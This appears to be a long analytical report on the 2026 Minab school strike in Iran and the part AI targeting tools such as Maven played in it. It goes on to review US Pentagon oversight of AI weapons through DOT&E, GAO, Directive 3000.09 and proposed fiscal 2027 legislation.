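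Later shoot-downs don't yet show whether the repairs worked. Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that an American pilot ejected from an F-16 on December 4, 2026, after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Investigators have not publicly blamed an automated system for that loss. Two days after the crash, the Pentagon officially replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Frank (2026) in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*. Anyone looking for repeated faults will now have to search the records under both terms.

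The $55 million and the 15 initiatives measure effort. The Navy could get better evidence of whether the fixes work by replaying that night's recorded tracks through the corrected software, with the IFF signals missing, and checking what appears on the screen. It could also disable a cruiser's IFF without warning during an exercise, just before a change of shift, and time how long the new watch takes to notice.

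## What did the reviews of the Minab school strike find?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon investigated but has not published its findings. Public information comes from satellite images, independent counts of the dead, a UN inquiry, and US officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The officials said the military's target database still listed the building as part of a naval base years after it had become a school. Published accounts differ on how much AI contributed.

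### The strike and its victims

The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, pieced the morning together from videos, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. One father drove away with his ten-year-old son ten minutes before the missiles hit, which was at about 10:45 according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The missiles struck at least five buildings in a compound that the school shared with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

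Published death tolls range from 156 to about 180. Airwars spent months checking names against open sources and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the total between 157 and 168, the Associated Press reports. The UN inquiry counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. The Associated Press treats this as the total, but CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports it as the number of children, with 14 adults also killed. In a July letter, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

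Airwars' count is the most useful of these because it is based on named people. It may still be too low, since nobody has published a complete list of the dead and many bodies were unrecognizable.

### A naval base that had become a school

The school building once belonged to the Guard base next door, but Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the evidence from commercial satellite images in a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026. Walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

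The American record of the site didn't change. Middle East Eye, citing The New York Times, reports that officers at Central Command created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to people briefed on the investigation. One analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database officers use to develop targets. The Decoder identifies that database as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

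Analysts reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". This could have happened if each reviewer saw the site listed as a naval base and asked only whether a naval base is a lawful target. Military lawyers also check Central Command's target list, but a lawyer who sees the same file has no more reason to object.

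The site was also a low priority. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles rather than Iran's navy. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs.

In July 2026, CNN's sources alleged that senior commanders had approved strikes on some Iranian targets despite warnings in the databases that the intelligence on them was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the system issued repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again.

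The warning changes who might be at fault. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets didn't know the building was a school, and that may be true. But a commander who saw the warning would have known that nobody had checked recently.

### What part did AI play?

The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that the US military was using AI in the war and said that humans make the final decisions on targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield in Iran. He said it also identified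 the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted attack plans. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes.

None of this shows that Maven chose the school. In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human error. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which analysts select long in advance and keep on a list compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, so it wouldn't have needed AI to find a fixed site on an old list. The sources also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new satellite images far faster than people can.

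That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because software could have compared the images only if someone had asked it to. According to the same sources, human reviewers normally check targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for closer analysis by computer vision. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab, and a reviewer who saw nothing odd would have had no reason to.

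Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg a broader list of causes: outdated intelligence and images, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and overreliance on AI. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the Bloomberg investigation, explains the overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff expected Maven, which draws on more than 150 data sources, to detect old or contradictory intelligence by itself, but it didn't do so for Minab.

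Palantir, the company that makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. After the strike, however, it added a function to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", in the report's words, quoted by Erfan. The change suggests that software could do a check that some staff thought was already in place, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since companies often add a safeguard after an accident.

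The March and September accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and others may then have relied on a tool to catch the error. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence, since they had worked on the review and could draw on six more months of its work. They may also have had a reason to shift some of the blame to software, because their colleagues had approved the target. Palantir has an interest in keeping blame off the software. The title of Erfan's article, which describes the Pentagon as blaming AI for the strike, is an overstatement, because the text lists AI as only one of three causes.

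Reports about Anthropic's Claude, which was used inside Maven, conflict more directly. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps other software identify points of interest. The disagreement may partly be about wording, since an analyst could reasonably call a ranked list of points of interest a list of suggested targets. Neither outlet reported that Claude suggested the school.

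The main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base by 2018 | Commercial satellite images, which outsiders can check |
| US forces used Maven and other AI tools in the war | Named officials, speaking publicly |
| A US missile hit the school | The UN inquiry, and unnamed officials' accounts of a preliminary US finding |
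| An analyst noticed the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings to save time | Unnamed sources, two of whom gave this motive |
| Staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence | Unnamed people involved in the review |

### The UN inquiry

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, published its findings on September 17. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission therefore rejected the explanations that a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base had hit the school. Its conclusion fits well with the explanation that the target record was outdated, because a wrong database entry leads to an accurate hit on the wrong building.

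The United States could have aimed at the building without knowing that it was a school. The mission found that the United States had acted recklessly, and it called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In their published replies, they attacked the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, but didn't address the point of impact.

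### Nine months of American review

Within a week, the US military had strong evidence that it was responsible for the strike. After a notable strike, it normally makes a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. Analysts had finished both by then, Cohen reported, and the results pointed to US forces. By March 11 the press had reported the preliminary finding and its explanation, which was outdated targeting data. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command.

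In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They linked the omission to an embarrassing third-stage assessment in 2025, which contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

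A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the formal investigation was supposed to replace the third stage and had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. The concern about independence has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work. But the general could have treated the agency's analysis as one piece of evidence among many, and one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time.

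The general submitted a report to Central Command in April. On May 19 Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the command was still reviewing the findings. An official said it needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. That may be a good reason to keep investigating, but the command reviewing the report had also conducted the strike.

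Cohen's sources said Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews, while commanders were still attacking Iran. This may have been the most dangerous part of the delay. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces had struck about 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. By the second week, officials knew enough that they could have ordered a new check of every target whose images were old, without first deciding who was at fault for Minab. No public source shows whether they ordered one.

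### Demands for the report

Members of Congress began asking questions in March. Asia Times (2026) reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked what role AI had played in the bombing and whether people had reviewed its output. More than 45 senators asked what earlier analysis of the building existed, according to the Associated Press. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that even some well-placed lawmakers knew little about how AI was being used.

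Twenty-five Democratic senators asked on July 13 for the complete report, an unclassified version, a briefing, and a plan to prevent a repeat, all within a week. On July 24, Kaine asked more specific questions, including how an analyst formally reports a doubt about a target and what review must follow. The answers to those two questions would show whether the 2019 note failed because one tool was badly connected or because there was no proper channel for it.

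Pressure came from Democrats and from Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services and Intelligence committees, who said that Congress hadn't received enough information and that he expected a full report. A Senate draft of the annual defense bill would have withheld much of the travel money for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon delivered its unredacted civilian harm investigations, WOKV (2026) reported in June.

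Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Trump, who had first blamed Iran, told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report, though he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. That strike was easier to investigate because it involved one missile and a few hours of surveillance, but this doesn't explain why the Pentagon hasn't released even a short statement of what it knows about Minab.

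*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports part of that warning, regardless of Maven's role. People approved the target, but their approval did not protect anyone because they relied on an incorrect file.

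In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, and that it had been almost finished for months (relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The findings were still secret when O'Connor wrote on November 26.

### Which control could have caught the mistake?

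If the anonymous accounts are right, there were several chances to save the school, and they called for different controls:

| Reported failure | Control | What it would have involved |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Data check | Enter a trial note in the tool and see whether the target record changes |
| Reviewers kept renewing the target on old evidence | Data check | Make a target lapse unless someone has compared it with a recent image |
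| Staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence | Operator test | Give staff some stale records at a wartime pace and count how many get through |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Monitoring | Count the dismissed warnings during planning and report them to someone outside the command |
| Known faults in the databases stayed unrepaired | Earlier review | Give each fault an owner, a deadline and a retest |

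A test of Maven's image recognition isn't in the table because it would probably have missed a wrong entry in the target file.

A data check would have to cover every target. Suppose testers had compared 300 randomly chosen target records with new satellite images and found no errors. By the 3/n rule, they could conclude that the error rate was below about 1 percent. A day with 1,000 strikes, like the first day of this war, could still include almost ten strikes on wrongly described sites.

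Checking all of the targets would have been feasible. If an analyst needs half an hour to look at a recent image and search for the site's name, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. By Bloomberg's count, Central Command's civilian harm team once had ten people, who could have finished in a little over a working week. After the cuts, the team had one person, who would have needed more than twelve weeks. According to the senators' letter, the administration spent weeks planning the war, so there was enough time for the checks but not enough staff. Nobody from the team checked the Minab site before the strike.

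The cuts can't be the whole explanation, though. They removed people who might have fixed the problem, but they began in 2025, when the analyst's note had already gone unread for six years. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped work on updating the military's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. But he also said that people at the Pentagon had known the lists were out of date while he worked there.

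An operator test might have been the easiest way to discover the misunderstanding about Maven. Testers could have asked twenty targeting officers whether the software checks the age of its intelligence. If half had said yes, the Pentagon would have known that it needed a warning on the screen, better training, or the function that Palantir later added.

Monitoring could have revealed the bypassed warnings in time only if somebody had looked before the war, because the school was hit on the first day. It also matters how common the warnings were. If 20 of 1,000 targets had one, ignoring them would be hard to excuse. If 700 did, the officers had probably learned to dismiss them, and the better remedy would have been to rank the warnings. A warning about a site with old images and new walls should rank well above one about an isolated radar station that nobody has photographed lately.

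Earlier reviews had described much of the problem. In May 1999, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the databases for checking targets still listed the embassy at its old address. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. In 2020, GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database system. Another review with the same finding won't protect anyone unless someone is required to act on it.

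Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. Palantir's new function is one such feature, and it needs its own test. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the function flags 4 of them along with a tenth of the correct ones. Analysts would then have about 104 targets to check, or 52 hours of work instead of 500. That would be very useful, but the function would still miss one wrong target, which could be a school. Officers who assumed that the software had cleared every unflagged target would repeat the mistake that Bloomberg's sources described.

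### What the public record can't settle

The most important open question about AI's role is whether Maven presented the school to an officer as a target, or was only used for planning after people had taken the school from the old list. The system's logs should show this, if Central Command kept them. They should also show whether the warnings about old intelligence appeared on the approving officer's screen or stayed in another database that the officer never opened. This matters because dismissing a visible warning is a very different mistake from never seeing it.

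It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but does not report whether it used this procedure. No public source establishes whether anyone looked at a new image of the site in the two days before the strike.

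Bloomberg counted two Tomahawks that hit the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press couldn't verify how many munitions hit the building. The larger unknown is how many of the other targets had the same warning about old intelligence, and how many of those the military checked again after it learned about the school.

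## Who oversees testing and reviews in the United States?

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 asking about the Minab strike, and the findings were still secret in late November. Congress approves the Pentagon's budget and writes the laws it works under, so weaker overseers can expect at least as much trouble. Some of them can hold a system back, while others can only collect evidence and publish what they find:

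| Overseer | Evidence it can get | Power to delay or stop a system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office | The developer's data, if the contract requires it | Can hold back a version and pay for more tests | Its staff want the program to succeed |
| Service test agency | Results of its own trials | Can report that a system failed or that a trial is incomplete | It belongs to the service that wants the system |
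| DOT&E | Test plans and data for programs on its list | Can refuse to approve a major program's test plan | Small staff, and many programs aren't on the list |
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Test results and a legal review | Can refuse approval | They see only certain autonomous weapons |
| Chief AI office | Reports from the services on their AI work | Writes policy and guidance, with no general veto | The services carry out the guidance themselves |
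| Inspector general | Nearly all Pentagon records | None | The defense secretary can block some inquiries on security grounds |
| GAO | Pentagon records | None | It can't make the Pentagon take its advice |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Can ban a system or withhold money | It needs majorities, and usually the president's signature |

DOT&E can delay a major weapon program but can't veto it. As GAO explained in December 2025, the law requires DOT&E to approve the plan for every operational test of such a program before the test can start. DOT&E must also report the results to the defense secretary and Congress before full-rate production begins. The secretary can still buy the weapon even if DOT&E reports that it doesn't work. A bad report matters mainly because Congress may respond by cutting the program's funding.

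The inspector general and GAO can't order changes, but they can keep checking whether officials did what they promised. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, which examines how the office governs and buys AI, lists a recommendation as "resolved" once officials have agreed to act or proposed a suitable fix, and as "closed" only after the inspector general has verified the fix. When the evaluation came out, one part of its recommendation to the office was closed and the other was resolved but not closed.

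The Pentagon can take years to carry out changes it has agreed to make. GAO had recommended that it set a timetable for identifying its AI workers. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. In October 2026 GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out its earlier AI recommendations, which is about the strongest step GAO can take.

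### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Only the senior reviewers have the specific job of saying yes or no to autonomy in a weapon. Whether a system reaches them depends on how the military packages it. Suppose the army builds the launcher recognizer into three products:

- A drone attacks any launcher that the recognizer finds, with no further approval. It is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review.
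- A missile uses the recognizer to home in on the one launcher an operator has picked. It is a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's rules on design and testing apply, but it needs no senior review.
- A screen at headquarters lists launchers and recommends which to strike. It isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply.

All three products would make the same mistake about a drilling rig.

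The drone would go through senior review twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They need evidence that the drone works in realistic conditions, resists tampering, and will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander set. Military lawyers must also have reviewed it.

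Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. The main exemption is for weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Missiles may leave a crew only seconds to react, so there is good reason to let these weapons act quickly. But the exemption probably covers many uses of Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in the friendly-fire shoot-downs of 2003 and 2024. Exempt weapons still need testing, but the three officials never examine the results together.

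The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for an urgent need, but lawyers must still review the system. A waiver could make sense for a drone that has done well in tests and is waiting for a meeting. It would be much riskier for one that nobody has tested against decoys, because that evidence is just as important when the need is urgent.

The directive does not cover decision-support systems because a person formally makes the decision. This exclusion applies regardless of how much thought the person gives each decision. An officer who approves 240 recommendations in an hour is counted as making 240 decisions, but like the operators in the recognizer's tests, the officer may have stopped checking the recommendations.

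There are practical reasons for limiting the directive to weapons. A rule for everything that influences a strike could cover weather forecasts, maps and spreadsheets, which is more than three of the Pentagon's busiest officials can review. If each official spent two hours on each of the 378 AI use cases the Pentagon reported in February 2026, the reviews would take each of them about 19 working weeks. A lower-level review for targeting tools would be more practical. Targeting tools outside the directive still get some oversight, because the ordinary rules for operational testing cover them.

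The directive's central requirement is also vague. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Some vagueness is useful, because defending a ship under missile attack requires a different amount of human judgment than a planned strike on a building. But it also makes it hard to design a test that a weapon could clearly fail. The directive is Pentagon policy rather than law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

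### DOT&E after the cuts

DOT&E has checked operational testing for more than four decades. Its action officers, who each follow a set of programs, read test plans, examine data and judge whether a trial was realistic enough. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink and to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law.

Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives the main figures from the audit that GAO published in June 2026:

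| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered; 45 by September 2025 |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programs per civilian post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The last row divides the number of programs by the number of posts. This is only a rough measure of workload, because some posts are administrative and the figures leave out military staff. Programs per post rose by about 80 percent, even though the list of programs had shrunk by a third. With only the 30 posts that Hegseth ordered, there would have been 5.8 programs per post.

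The list had held between 237 and 266 programs for the previous four years. DOT&E removed some programs for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing, cancellations and mergers, and others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight. Action officers told GAO that they had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, although a shorter list might have let the office follow each program better. They mentioned gaps in electronic warfare, a serious problem when jamming can cut a drone off from its operator.

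The changes also disrupted everyday work. Hegseth's memo ended contractor support within seven days, and halting one support contract interrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff lost secure workspaces, which made it harder to oversee tests involving classified information.

GAO carried out the audit between January and June 2026. Its evidence about the quality of oversight comes largely from the action officers, who had just seen many colleagues lose their jobs and had a reason to stress the damage. GAO doesn't report any case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts. This is weak reassurance, because GAO warns of "undocumented" shortfalls. A fault that nobody records during testing may first be noticed in combat, and even then people may not connect it with a missing test.

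The cuts could particularly affect AI testing. DOT&E closed one directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and another that handled networked systems, space and missile defense. It created new units for cyber and space, and staffed them faster than most of the office. Cyber specialists can help test whether an intruder could alter a model's output, but they may not know how to judge whether the model's test footage was independent.

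### Fifteen of 110 fast-track efforts

DOT&E's coverage is weakest for fast-track programs. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition lets a service build a prototype or field a fairly mature system within about five years, without many of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts.

The 2025 cuts probably aren't the only cause of DOT&E's thin coverage. The fast track falls outside the office's formal mandate, and in fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to watch more of these efforts, so someone already thought it was watching too few. The 15 it watches could also include the largest or most dangerous efforts, in which case DOT&E watches more than 14 percent of the risk.

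But action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire testing that the law would otherwise require. If the army bought the recognizer as part of a major weapon, DOT&E would have to approve its operational test plan, but DOT&E might never see a plan if the army bought it as a rapid prototype. The army's own test agency could still run an excellent trial of the prototype, but nobody outside the army would have to check the trial.

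Congress has had trouble finding out how much the cuts matter. It told DOT&E to report within 60 days of a 2026 spending law on how the reorganization had affected testing, but DOT&E hadn't done so by May 2026 and was still analyzing its workload in June.

GAO made no formal recommendations but raised questions for lawmakers, including whether to write fast-track programs into DOT&E's legal mandate and whether the office needs its own store of test data, which a contractor now manages. It also raised a question about the rank of DOT&E's deputy directors. They used to rank roughly level with a two-star general, but after the cuts, action officers without supervisory authority took over their roles. A more junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a test was inadequate. DOT&E's director told GAO he was working to make the roles senior supervisory posts, though still below the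 old rank.

### Do AI projects follow the Pentagon's own guidelines?

The chief AI office is supposed to make sure that the military uses AI responsibly, but it can do little more than write guidance. Each service or agency finds the people and money to follow it. Until August 2025 the office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The Pentagon then had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering, which put it one level further from the secretary.

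For its October 2026 report, GAO examined whether this arrangement works. It surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June 12 and August 14, 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered for one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports several of the answers:

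| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 didn't know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps toward them |

The three "don't know" answers are worrying because monitoring depends on logs and checks that engineers need to build in early. A project whose staff don't know whether anyone will monitor it may not be collecting the right data. The four offices with no identified risks are harder to judge, since their projects may be harmless or nobody may have looked for risks.

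The survey can't show how common these problems are because it covered only ten projects, less than 3 percent of the 378 the Pentagon had counted. Officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher. GAO did the survey months before the January 2026 AI strategy, so the answers don't show what the strategy changed, although GAO updated its project descriptions through March 2026.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to solve shared problems, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they had during that period. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had difficulty finding out what others did.

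Officials also thought they were unlikely to fill the seven vacant posts in the office's responsible-AI division during the restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

Better tools and contracts would help with some problems more than extra staff would. The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where much of the work on targeting presumably takes place. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Without that information, testers can still measure how often a model is wrong, but they will struggle to tell whether the test footage resembles the training data.

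GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter stating who does what and how often it meets, and that it address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email, but in late October both were still open, with no completion date. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon will act, because its 2022 plan had already called for a charter, and four years later GAO warned that the council was "at risk of lapsing again" without one.

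### The case for speed

Hegseth has argued for taking more risk in buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of the Pentagon's buying system. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because troops have to fight with a worse system while they wait for a better one, and testers' reports rarely include the people harmed by the wait.

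In its field trial, the recognizer gave the brigade timely warning of seven more launchers in a week. If that was typical, a brigade that waits four weeks for a test misses 28 such warnings. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the test would reveal a fault that would otherwise cause one mistaken strike a month for a year. The test then prevents three mistaken strikes on average. If the chance is only one in a hundred, it prevents about one strike for every eight tests, and the case for fielding the tool before the test is much stronger. Officials can't know these chances exactly, but they should at least estimate them before they cut a test or insist on one.

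The Pentagon also has good reason to be impatient. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major weapon programs were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. An AI model chosen at the start of a 12-year program would be out of date by the time that capability was delivered.

Delays often become visible during testing, but GAO mostly blames earlier decisions. Its December 2025 report compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because programs start with unrealistic plans and tests later reveal the problems. Skipping the test would leave those problems in place. A four-week test takes up less than 1 percent of a 12-year program, so cutting it would save little time. For a chatbot-style model that the Pentagon wants in use within 30 days of release, the same test would take up nearly all the time available.

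The January 2026 AI strategy turned this preference for speed into orders. It set new timelines, called for a "wartime footing" and directed the chief AI office to align existing AI policy with the strategy. Its 30-day target for new models and its board to remove barriers give officials far more reason to rush a test than to extend it. But the strategy also asks for metrics on how new AI affects the mission. Good operational trials measure this, so testers could cite the request to defend them.

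The strategy also says the Pentagon should use models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments and their commanders, not software vendors, should decide how to fight. But a company may forbid a use partly because it thinks its model isn't reliable enough for it. If the Pentagon removes that limit, its own testers have to find out whether the company was right.

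### Testing earlier instead of testing less

A service can often save time by starting tests sooner and repeating fewer of them. For its December 2025 report, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies:

- involve testers in the first decisions about a program
- test repeatedly while the design is still changing
- use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product, and digital threads, which link its design and test data
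- keep asking users what they need

GAO worked on the report from August 2023 to December 2025. It read policies and plans, visited a main test organization in each of the three military departments, and examined documents from eight weapon programs. Policies for software and for urgent needs included some of the practices. Policies for major weapons and the fast track, where most of the money goes, largely didn't, and GAO found no evidence that the eight programs had applied the practices. It looked at written rules and plans, so some testers may informally follow more of the practices than the documents show.

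Complaints about duplicated testing have some merit. A contractor may fly a drone over a range, government developmental testers may fly much the same route, and operational testers may fly it again because nobody planned the earlier flights to meet their standards. In a report that GAO reviewed, the Defense Science Board recommended counting checks made before a program formally starts, so that testers don't have to repeat them. Pentagon policy already encourages integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data.

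Sharing test findings early can save developers weeks. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically withheld their findings until they had signed the final report, so developers could spend that time building on a fault the testers had already found. Testers of the recognizer could tell developers the same day that it had failed on footage shot at dusk, without handing over the footage. Some repeat testing is still worthwhile, because a second team with its own footage can discover that the first team filmed launchers only in open ground.

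In 2023, a research and engineering official proposed a larger change called "Test and Evaluation as a Continuum". Testing would begin when the military identifies a need and continue as the system and the enemy change. Testers would check a fixed list of requirements and also judge how the system behaves in a mission. This approach suits AI well because a model may change many times after fielding. The proposal had not become Pentagon policy or general practice by the time of GAO's report.

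Digital tools could make continuous testing affordable. The Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges and can simulate weather that isn't present on the day of a test. Like any other simulator, these models need validation, and they also need funding. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on programs for their funding, so smaller programs struggle to pay for such tools. This arrangement also gives a program some influence over the tools available to its testers.

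GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly to write the four practices into policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but GAO stood by all 13.

Hegseth's November 2025 overhaul includes some of the same ideas, such as modern test infrastructure and a more adaptable approach, but it also orders less test oversight. GAO had finished its draft several months earlier and didn't assess the overhaul. Evidence for earlier testing doesn't support lighter oversight, which is a separate reform. If anything, continuous testing produces more results for independent reviewers to check, and DOT&E now has fewer people to check them.

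### What Congress proposed for 2027

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes how the fiscal 2027 defense bill took shape after a year of public disagreements and frustrations between Congress and the Pentagon. The House subcommittee that proposed the AI incident program also proposed two changes to how the Pentagon approves AI.

Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. According to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, the new rules would cover autonomous weapons and AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, so they would apply to the recognizer's headquarters screen. The Pentagon would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement, records that auditors can check, and "rapid revalidation". These requirements would depend on risk,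 so a tool that recommends targets could face a stricter review than one that plans fuel deliveries.

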